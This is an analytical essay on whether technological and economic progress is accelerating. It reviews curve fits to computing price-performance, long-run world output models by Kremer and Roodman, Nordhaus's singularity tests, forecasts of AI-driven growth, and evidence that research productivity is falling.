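In all six series, λ was statistically significantly below zero. This is direct evidence of proportional acceleration that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of which inventions were important. The six results are not fully independent, however, because a series for speed and a series for speed per dollar include many of the same machines.

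### Three curves for the same data

Nagy and colleagues could reject the exponential but could not determine which curve should replace it. They compared the hyperbola above, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponentials with different growth rates that meet at a break. They estimated the date of the break from the data, because choosing it by eye can support almost any conclusion.

A more flexible curve will usually fit better, so they scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but adds a penalty for every adjustable number. The simple exponential has four adjustable numbers, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the pair of exponentials has six. Even with its larger penalty, the pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential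 on four. But the differences were too small to establish which curve is best. The curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely only afterwards.

All three curves show acceleration, since growth was faster at the end of the data than at the beginning. If a pair of exponentials is the right fit, growth sped up once, at the break, and has been steady since, whereas if either of the other curves is right, doubling times should have kept shrinking after 2011.

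The date of the hyperbola's singularity is very sensitive to λ. If performance now doubles every year, the singularity is 29 years away with a λ of −0.05 and 72 years away with a λ of −0.02. Nagy and colleagues judged the margins of error much too large for the dates to be meaningful.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argued in a shorter piece, *The singularity as a phase transition*, that a hyperbolic trend must give way to something else before its singularity. Korotayev later made the same argument. It is correct, but it tells us about the future of computing only if the hyperbola is the right curve, which the longer paper had not been able to show.

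The longer paper also derives the formula from a probability model. It supposes that an innovation is complete only when engineers have met the last of many separate requirements, and that the date of this last step follows one of three standard probability distributions. With a further assumption about how costs add up, one distribution leads to growth that is slower than exponential, one to exponential growth, and one to growth that is faster than exponential. Growth is faster than exponential when the last step has a latest possible date, which is the singularity. The model doesn't explain why there should be a latest possible date.

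### The break around the Second World War

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) tracked computing from hand calculation in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. The inflation-adjusted price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the fall coming after the mid-1940s. The faster decline most likely began in 1944, though the data could not clearly distinguish that year from neighbouring ones. Before then, computing had improved by about 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy.

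Converted into doubling times, his growth rates look like this:

| Change between | Years for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| Hand calculation and the late 19th century | 18 |
| Late 19th century and 1900–39 | 63 |
| 1900–39 and the 1940s | 13 |
| 1940s and 1950s | 1.8 |
| 1950s and 1960s | 1.6 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 2.2 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 2.4 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.9 |
| 1990s and 2000–06 | 1.1 |

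Doubling times for computer performance fell sharply when electronic computers replaced mechanical ones, rose slowly for about three decades, and then fell by more than half. Nordhaus found a second significant acceleration starting in 1985. Under hyperbolic growth, doubling times would have shrunk steadily.

The early figures are uncertain. Nordhaus had data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. Even the speed of an abacus depends on who is using it. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. From the champion's times, Nordhaus worked out that an abacus was about four and a half times as fast as calculating by hand. But the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required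 users to be only about 10% faster than someone calculating by hand.

Other writers found faster progress before the war than Nordhaus did. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, credited mechanical calculators with a thousandfold gain in speed over hand methods between 1900 and 1940, whereas Nordhaus put the best pre-war machines at ten to 100 times the speed of hand calculation. The computer scientist Jim Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, estimated that the price-performance of computing doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with the separate electronic components of 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. The rate of improvement rose about threefold between the first two periods on Gray's figures, but more than tenfold around the war on Nordhaus's. All three agree that doubling times were much shorter at the end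 of the twentieth century than at its start.

### Did doubling times keep shrinking?

Koh and Magee's database dates from 2006, so it could show little of the effect of the end of Dennard scaling around 2004. Under Dennard scaling, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on its number of transistors, so for decades designers could double the number without producing more heat. After it ended, the clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second, soon stopped rising. Makers turned to putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps most with work that can be split into parts.

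Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 using industry-standard tests based on real applications. Processor performance had risen about a hundredfold since 2000. The time needed to finish a single task fell more slowly after 2005, but the number of tasks finished per hour kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015, when that growth slowed too. The cost of computing kept falling rapidly, though more slowly from the mid-2010s. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as possible turning points, so the slowdowns may not have begun exactly then. Their tests mainly cover high-end servers.

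Growth in computer memory capacity slowed earlier. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote a textbook account of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. For 20 years, the capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years, or doubled every year and a half. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Hard disk prices fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. They then rose for a while before staying comparatively flat. A series that includes only records and ends in 2014 would have missed this stall.

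Muehlhauser and Rieber still found exponential growth in instructions per second per dollar. A year later, *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) used theoretical peak speed and scores on a popular benchmark instead, and reported a sharp slowdown. The table compares its figures with those for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that carry out most AI work, and for AI chips more broadly. The GPU estimates come from *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI. A later figure for AI hardware comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, by Epoch AI researcher Robi Rahman (2024). The last row comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

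| Performance per dollar | Years to double |
|---|---|
| About 1990 to 2015 (AI Impacts) | 1.2 |
| The last six to eight years before 2015 (AI Impacts) | 3 to 5 |
| Best GPUs available at any time (Epoch AI) | 2.95 |
| GPUs typical of machine-learning research (Epoch AI) | 2.07 |
| AI hardware, as estimated in 2024 (Rahman) | 2.6 |
| AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 |

The last figure is still current, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, gives the same growth rate of 49% a year. The fall in doubling time from 2.6 years to 1.7 may not mean that progress is accelerating again, because the 1.7 is an average over all chips sold, weighted by spending, and covers only three years. From 2023 to mid-2024 price-performance grew by just 6% a year, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The margin of error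 runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what they cost to procure, which makes them look better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

A longer comparison from the same data shows no sign of acceleration. Nvidia's GB300, which began to sell in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, again an average of one doubling every 1.7 years.

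Other measures of AI hardware grow at similar rates. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that speed in a standard number format has risen by 36% a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that energy efficiency doubles every two years. All of these rates are slower than the doubling about once a year that Nordhaus and Gray reported for the 1990s.

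Doubling times did not keep shrinking after 2011. They lengthened for ordinary processors and memory, and have fluctuated around two years for AI chips. If the hyperbola or the double exponential had continued, doubling times would be well under a year by now. The pair of exponentials fits the later data best because it doesn't require further acceleration, but it did not predict the slowdown in processors either.

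The online post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that doubling times of two to three years are poor guides to the future, because Kurzweil's long curve of computing per dollar continues essentially unabated from 1900 to 2023. But computing improved so slowly before 1940 that a curve this long will bend upwards whatever happened in the last two decades. To find out whether acceleration has continued, we have to look at the recent part separately. The post is more convincing if it means that slowdowns can be temporary. In Nordhaus's figures, doubling times lengthened between the 1950s and the 1980s, and someone writing in 1984 might reasonably have concluded that the acceleration was over.

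Computing used for AI has grown much faster than its price-performance. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips increase computation per dollar 1.49-fold a year, and multiplying this by 3.5 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending rather than better price-performance.

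### Steady rates in 28 kinds of technology

Magee and his colleagues went on to measure technologies outside computing. Magee, Basnet and colleagues, in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), studied technological domains, each of which covers devices that serve one function and draw on one body of knowledge. In the 28 domains they measured, improvement rates run from 3% to 65% a year, so performance doubles in about 23 years in the slowest and in about one year in the fastest. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists some of the faster ones:

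| Domain | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Optical transmission of information | 65.1% |
| Wireless transmission | 50.4% |
| Storage on chips | 43.2% |
| Magnetic storage | 31.9% |
| Optical storage | 27.1% |
| Electrical transmission | 14.3% |

Magee and colleagues model each domain as a steady exponential, whereas Nagy and colleagues reject steady exponentials in much of the same field. The two findings are compatible because Nagy and colleagues follow a function from one domain to the next, as in their series for transmission, which goes from electrical cables to optical fibre. If electrical transmission improves by 14% a year and optical transmission by 65%, the best available performance will grow at 14% until fibre overtakes cable and at 65% afterwards, even though each technology improves at a constant rate. Users get a real acceleration, but it continues only if engineers keep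 finding successors that improve faster than the technologies they replace.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, explain why progress within a domain should be exponential. Inventors mostly combine existing ideas, and each successful combination adds to the stock of ideas available for the next. The Wright brothers, for example, borrowed from cycling the idea that the rider must constantly control the machine, and from birds the idea of adjusting the wing tips. In the model, science also supplies new ideas, so the combinations don't run out. As in Kurzweil's equations, this feedback produces growth at a constant percentage rate, not a rising one.

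In the model, some domains improve faster than others for two reasons. The first is how strongly the parts of a device affect each other. Engineers can change part of a computer chip without redesigning everything around it, but changing one part of a machine that carries a lot of power tends to cause problems elsewhere, such as waste heat. The second is how performance depends on size. For example, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts costs by about 40%, while other technologies benefit to a greater or lesser degree from a change in size.

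Energy technology seems to fit the steady pattern too. Nintil's blog post *No great technological stagnation* quotes a later study by Koh and Magee, who found rates of progress so consistent that they hesitated to accept theories of clear breaks between technological eras. Some of the trends were levelling off, but the post found no general slowdown since the 1970s.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts US patents into 1,757 domains and uses the patents to estimate how fast each domain improves, including domains where performance has not been measured. The estimates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. Patents had already proved informative about domains with measured performance. In one earlier model, described in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, patent citations and publication dates accounted for about three quarters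 of the variation in improvement rates.

The measured domains contain less than 15% of US patents, so most of these rates are extrapolations. The highest rate is more than three times any rate in the 28 domains that such models are based on. Singh, Triulzi and Magee also give each domain a single constant rate. Their estimates are useful for comparing technologies, but not for determining whether any one of them has accelerated.

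### Eight centuries of small arms

The longest series covers infantry weapons. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), all at a US Army research laboratory, compared more than 120 weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single property was an adequate measure of progress. For example, by their figures, a ball from a Brown Bess musket of 1722 left the barrel with about twice the energy of a bullet from the M27 assault rifle of 2008.

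They therefore combined four properties into an index by raising each to a power and multiplying the results. In their preferred version, the powers are 2.0 for projectile speed, 2.35 for effective range, 0.61 for projectile mass and 0.39 for rate of fire. The index rises superexponentially. On their fitted curve, its doubling time fell from about 45 years in 1600 to about 23 years in 2000.

Kott and colleagues chose those powers to make the index follow a given growth curve as closely as possible, rather than fixing them in advance, and did this separately for five curves. R² was 0.942 for the exponential and between 0.950 and 0.961 for the four superexponential curves, so even the exponential fits well when the powers are chosen to match it.

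Kott and colleagues rejected it mainly because its version of the index raised rate of fire to a power of only 0.02, which made no military sense to them. The Berdan rifle of 1870 fired 7 rounds a minute, and the M27 fires up to 700. With a power of 0.02, this hundredfold gain raises the index by about 10%. With a power of 0.39, it raises the index sixfold, and nearly all of that increase comes late in the series. The case for acceleration therefore depends on their judgement that rate of fire matters, which is reasonable, but a different judgement could have removed the acceleration.

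The highest R² came from two exponential curves with a break in 1832, around the time of the percussion cap and other major improvements in firearms. Kott and colleagues preferred a smooth curve because it was simpler and its forecasts from past data had smaller errors. As with computers, the data don't distinguish a gradual acceleration from a single jump.

### Which technologies get measured

Long performance records favour successful technologies, because researchers can follow a technology for a century only if people kept making it and recording its performance. In *Toward an evolutionary theory of technological change*, a set of lecture slides, Farmer (2015) plots the prices of selected technologies since 1960 next to those of commodities such as maize, tin and cotton. The chart's scale spans twelve powers of ten, almost all of it needed for the technologies. Many of the selected technologies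 are in computing and data storage, but the chart also includes air fares and lead-acid batteries.

Choosing successful technologies makes progress look faster, but it creates the appearance of acceleration only if their success was recent. Nobody in 1900 would have picked calculating machines as the main example of technical progress. We pick them because they improved so quickly after 1945, so the series is bound to start slowly and end fast. Technologies that improved quickly in the nineteenth century and slowly since would show the opposite pattern, but they are missing from a database about information.

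The choice of measure can have a similar effect, because a writer who always switches to whichever measure is still rising will never find a slowdown. When clock speed stalled, for example, writers who had used it could switch to transistors per chip or computations per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that most buyers care about computations per dollar, so switching to that measure is sensible.

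The small-arms study is less open to this objection, because armies needed infantry weapons throughout the eight centuries, so there was no need to choose them for their recent progress. A fairer survey would list the things people needed in, say, 1850, such as heating, transport, cloth and calculation, and follow all of them to the present. It would still need a way to weigh gains in computing against gains in heating. Economists use prices for this, which is one reason to look next at the size of the whole economy.

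## The world economy and population since the start of farming

Economists have estimated world population and total output back to the start of farming, around 10,000 BCE. Neither measures technology directly, but for most of history better technology mainly led to more people. A village that learned to irrigate its fields could feed more children, and within a few generations the larger population used up the gain, leaving income per person close to subsistence. Since about 1800, better technology has increasingly raised incomes instead. Total output, which is population multiplied by income per person, reflects both effects.

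Output also rises for reasons that have little to do with invention, as when people clear more land or a poor country adopts methods that rich ones already use. Output figures also leave out much of the benefit of new products such as antibiotics, which no amount of money could buy in 1800. The economist Brad De Long tried to correct for this by multiplying output growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, left the correction out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and he could not say by how much. Correcting only the last two centuries would itself add acceleration to the series.

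### Kremer's feedback between people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer set out a feedback that would make growth speed up. It begins with people producing ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. And unlike a plough, an idea can serve everyone at once. Technology, A, therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, P:

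growth rate of A = c·P

Ideas then raise output. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before, and output is

Y = A·P^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Finally, output feeds more people. Population grows until income per person, Y/P, is back at the subsistence level, m. This gives P^(1−α) = A/m, so a 1% improvement in technology raises population by 1/(1−α) percent. Combining the three steps gives

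growth rate of P = c/(1−α) × P.

The population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose α is ½ and 10 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year. Their population then grows by 0.04% a year, and by 0.08% a year once it reaches 20 million. The first doubling takes 1,250 years, the second 625 and the third about 313. This is hyperbolic growth, with B = 1 in the equation g = s·y^B from the first section.

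Feedback alone doesn't guarantee this result, as Kurzweil's basic equations showed. Kremer gets acceleration because he assumes that a larger population raises the percentage rate at which technology improves. He would still get acceleration under the weaker assumption that each idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The same steps then give B = α, so with α at ½, doubling the population raises its growth rate by 41% instead of 100%.

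Roodman gives an example that doesn't depend on subsistence incomes. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. One more generation would raise output 49-fold. If technology instead grew at a fixed rate set from outside the economy, as in Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth would settle at a steady percentage.

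Kremer also tested the idea on regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population, as his model predicts. The test is useful because it compares places as well as dates, but there were few such regions, and they differed in many ways besides population. Roodman considered fitting his own model to separate continents but decided the data were too thin. The standard source has only seven estimates for the Americas up to 1500.

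### Roodman's fit

Roodman fitted the equation g = s·y^B to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, adding a constant rate of loss and random shocks. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year, which is four million people at $400 each in 1990 dollars, and ends at about $74 trillion. In his preferred version, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises its growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes roughly two thirds as long.

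The shocks matter because their effects last, so an early plague can delay everything that follows by centuries. Roodman used the fitted equation to simulate 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from 2019, half of them reach infinity by 2047. He takes the result to mean that an economy of this kind is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, and he doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources to a related model and let production use them up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

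*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) covers the years 1 to 1973 and treats income per person above subsistence as proportional to population, so total output above subsistence rises with the square of population. If population follows Kremer's curve, with B = 1, this part of output follows a curve with B = 0.5, close to the figure Roodman reached by a different method. Estimates of world output before modern statistics come largely from one economist, Angus Maddison, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

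Roodman also ran hindcasts, which hide the later part of the series and predict it from the earlier part. The model, using only data up to 1700, predicted much less growth than the Industrial Revolution brought. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the next two values, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would be scattered at random, so three high ones in a row suggest that growth in the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern.

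The fit is also worse for the series closest to technology. Roodman used income per person in France to represent productivity in the most advanced economies. It barely moved for thousands of years and then rose sharply, and a smooth curve can't easily fit both. In the typical simulation for France, income reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. The smooth acceleration in world output before 1800 mostly reflects population growth, so it is good evidence about technology only if population followed technology.

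### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who discussed these models online with Roodman and others, thinks the ancient data are too poor to show a smooth acceleration. In one set of error margins that Roodman uses, population estimates could be off by 100% in either direction for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. The estimates differ from each other by less than this, but mainly because later authors copied or adjusted earlier ones. Some authors also based their estimates on how many people a given form of agriculture could support, and to that extent, using population to measure technology is circular.

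Estimates of ancient output are even less certain. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no direct estimate of income per person and assumed that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think that incomes in Europe rose. To check how much errors might matter, he lowered all the early figures together and then raised them together, changing the earliest ones most. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that errors in the same direction would not change B much, but a mistake in a single important figure still might.

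The estimate for the year 1 is one such figure. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, calculated that if output grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 13,000 over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up well before factories. But he also noted that if the figure for the year 1 were too low by half, output might only have doubled by 1500. That slower rate would give a hundredfold rise over the earlier 10,000 years, which is believable. In Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700, B was between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth.

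Garfinkel finds it at least as plausible that growth jumped a few times as that it accelerated gradually. Foragers, farmers and industrial societies may each have had their own typical growth rate, because foragers couldn't accumulate much property, farmers depended on muscle, wind and wood, and industrial societies had coal, mass education and organised research. He cites radiocarbon evidence that population surged at different times in different regions as they took up intensive farming. He also thinks potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the rest of the world a one-off boost after 1500, which would make growth before the Industrial Revolution look more like a gradual build-up than it was. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes.

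They also disagreed about what to test. Garfinkel argued against the smooth theory, which he defined as growth roughly proportional to output, or B = 1. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero. Roodman is right about the general claim of acceleration. Evidence against B = 1 counts against Kremer's original version, but doubling times would still shrink if B were 0.5. Garfinkel's regression bears on the wider question because it could not rule out B = 0, though he put little weight on it because the data were poor.

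The economist Robin Hanson had modelled such jumps in 2000. As Roodman describes it, Hanson treated world output as a sum of several exponentials, one for each way of life. All of them were present from the start, but the faster-growing ones were at first too small to notice. Suppose 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year and the other 1% by 2%. Total growth is about 0.12% at first. After roughly 240 years the two parts are the same size and growth is just over 1%. After another 240 it is nearly 2%, where it stays. On a long timescale this looks like a sudden revolution, even though neither part's growth rate changed.

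Hanson compared the speed of each growth mode in his model with the one before and suggested that the next mode would double output in a matter of days. This extrapolation is very speculative because it relies on only a few past transitions. Roodman observed that if such revolutions kept coming at shorter and shorter intervals, they would also produce a singularity.

On either view, the growth rate was much higher in 1950 than in 1500, and higher in 1500 than among early foragers, so the output record supports the claim that progress has accelerated over the very long run. But if Hanson is right, the growth rate was steady for most of history and rose only during a few transitions, so past acceleration is no reason to expect more of it in any particular decade.

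### The break around 1960

Kremer's feedback works only if people use extra output to raise more children. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that population had grown faster than exponentially from the year 0 until 1970. But according to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a formula in which population becomes infinite in 2026, but it was out of date within a decade.

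Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Technology had earlier increased the population, but it may have helped cause this drop in fertility. One explanation, which Roodman builds into his larger model, is that advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each.

Output growth has not slowed as much as population growth, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. But since 1960 it has fallen further and further below what Roodman's model predicts. In the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for much of the time since 1820, income per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate, averaging 1.7% a year over that period. Yearly gains have therefore grown in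 absolute terms, but not as a percentage of income.

The earlier acceleration still happened, and the break is some evidence for Kremer's explanation, because his feedback should stop producing acceleration once rising incomes no longer lead people to have more children. One break isn't conclusive, though, since the postwar boom and its end also had other causes. The break is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the feedback to argue that acceleration will continue, because they need something other than births to keep increasing the number of ideas.

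More research spending could do this for a while. Most people in the past had no chance to do research, and a richer world can pay for more scientists and better equipment even if its population stops growing. Roodman notes that making silicon chips faster has become expensive, but that the world has more money than ever to spend on it. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Machines that could do research would restore the old feedback more fully, because people could then use economic output to add researchers directly, without waiting for children to grow up. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

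### Why cheaper computing may not speed up everything else

By the time Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, computing had improved enormously for decades, but economic growth had hardly changed. Information had become almost free to send, yet sending a parcel cheaply across the Pacific was no faster than a century earlier. In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) remarked that his copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship.

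Quiggin argued that the effect of cheap computing on the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for it, which is how much more people buy when the price falls. Suppose the price of computing halves. If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and their spending stays the same. If it is 0.5, they buy 41% more, so spending falls by 29%. If it is 2, they buy four times as much and spending doubles.

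Spending matters because a sector adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. Computing that improves by 40% a year adds about 2 percentage points to growth if it makes up 5% of the economy, but only 0.2 points if its share has shrunk to 0.5%. With an elasticity below 1, computing would end up like salt, which is very useful but so cheap that further improvement hardly matters. With an elasticity above 1, its share would keep rising and growth would speed up. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where productivity grew by 4 or 5% a year for decades, and then by around 70% a year for whatever could be digitised.

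Growth would stay near its usual 3% only if the elasticity were very close to 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, since a small change either way leads to a quite different economy. He suggested that the elasticity might be near 1 because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each further improvement of the same size takes a much larger increase in computation. A reader of *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), an earlier version of the argument, objected that elasticity is a symptom, not a cause, because whether people buy more and more computing depends on whether computers can take over nearly everything. Another reader thought that demand grows slowly because new uses for computers have to wait for other developments, as digital cameras did for cheap storage, email and the web.

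Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, and again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*. In the November version, Quiggin (2026) writes that computing's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant for decades. This balance probably would not have lasted so long by accident while computing became so much cheaper, so something seems to hold the elasticity near 1. The second reader's explanation fits this well. It also implies that the balance could tip if AI became able to develop the missing pieces itself. Quiggin thinks it somewhat more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave many others largely as they are, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

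### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, whose price series for computing goes back to 1850, asked the same question more formally. He defines an economic singularity as growth that rises without limit as information technology improves. In Nordhaus (2017), a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he points out that consumers may love their iPhones but can't eat what the phones produce, so whether a singularity happens depends on how easily information can replace other things.

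If consumers readily switch to goods that computing makes cheaper, economic growth rises towards the computing sector's growth rate, but no higher. Growth can rise without limit only if computers can also replace the other inputs to production, above all workers. Suppose a machine costs $5, produces $1 of output a year without human help, and never wears out. If its owners invest half of that output in more machines, the stock grows by 10% a year. At $2.50 a machine, the stock grows by 20%, and each further fall in price raises the rate again. But if every machine needs a worker, a shortage of workers soon limits growth, even if machines keep getting cheaper.

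Nordhaus looked for signs of either process in American data. His test of consumer demand covered 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. The other six tests concern production. The table gives the results as they stand in the published version, Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

| Expected before a singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods that get cheaper fastest | No; these goods tended to lose share |
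| Productivity growth speeds up | No; it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising, but about a century away |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No; outside computing, prices fell slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | No; it fell slightly relative to output |
| Information technology takes over the capital stock | Its share was rising, but slowly |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No |

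Capital's share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. It would approach 100% if machines needed no workers, as in the example of the $5 machine. According to the online post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the tests suggest that no such break will come before 2100.

Nordhaus's date is much less certain than his test results, because he extended slow trends in a straight line, and a new sector can barely register in national statistics until shortly before it dominates. If automated production made up 1% of the economy and doubled its share every two years, it would pass 50% in less than twelve years. Shortly before such growth began, all seven tests could have given much the same results as those in the table. The results are therefore better evidence that a takeover had not yet started than that one was a century away.

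Productivity is the most direct test of whether technological progress in general is accelerating. Nordhaus accepts that productivity grows much faster now than it did before the Industrial Revolution. But productivity growth across the American economy did not rise lastingly during the decades when computing improved most. Computers may have prevented a worse slowdown, or some of their benefits may not appear in the statistics. Even so, measured by productivity, technology's percentage rate of improvement was not rising in the early twenty-first century.

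### Growth forecasts in the AI boom

In September 2026, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas put current growth in advanced economies at around 2% a year in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They were responding to much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15%, and the AI investor and writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Coefficient Giving reports an estimate by its researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI has about a 50% chance of raising world growth to 20–30% a year by 2050.

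Moll and Imas agree that AI is improving explosively and that, in a standard growth model, this can lead to explosive economic growth once machines replace workers, but they have doubts about the timing. They advise readers to think first about how rich people will be in fifteen years and only then about growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year would make a country twice as rich in fifteen years, while 16.6% would make it ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in thirty years.

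They argue that growth above 10% within ten to fifteen years would require five things together. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and consumers would have to keep spending on whatever had been automated. Firms would have to invest and find buyers for what they produced. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gain intact, and AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technological progress sped up sharply. Quiggin and Nordhaus set much the same condition about consumers. If people spend their savings from cheap software on housing, land and personal care, sectors with slow productivity growth come to dominate the economy and hold back its growth.

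The five conditions are not independent, since AI that could automate most research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. Listing them separately can therefore make explosive growth look less likely than it is. But Moll and Imas have bet money that growth in American income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They also mention that Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario.

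These critics of the explosive forecasts consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. At 2%, an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 4.7% it doubles in 15. So even they think the growth rate could more than double within fifteen years, which would be a large proportional acceleration after decades without one.

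## Research effort, discoveries and the case for a slowdown

Now that world population is growing more slowly, progress can keep speeding up only if a larger share of people go into research or each researcher achieves more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort had grown enormously but that each researcher achieved much less. They call the second quantity research productivity and define it as

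research productivity = percentage growth rate ÷ number of researchers.

If 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and it later takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved, even though yields are growing as fast as before. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so they say a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average earnings of graduates. This treats money spent on equipment as if it were researchers' pay, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less.

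### The rising cost of Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at about 40 makers of chips and chip-making equipment rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have doubled the number of transistors every six weeks.

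Progress was steady because effort grew just fast enough to offset the fall in research productivity. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the companies had stopped expanding their research, and if the difficulty of each doubling depends on how far chips have already come, progress would have slowed gradually, with the next doublings taking 2.3, 2.6 and 3 years.

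Researchers became far more productive if their output is measured in transistors instead of percentages. A year's progress in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a year's progress in 1971. Maintaining the same percentage growth became harder and took 18 times the research effort, but the number of transistors added per researcher still rose about 165,000-fold.

The factor of 18 depends on which research Bloom and colleagues counted. When they included only the share of each company's research that matched its share of chip patents, the factor was 8. When they applied this method to Intel and AMD alone, it was 352, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. All their versions show a large fall in research productivity. They would overstate the fall if the records missed more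 of the early research than of the later research.

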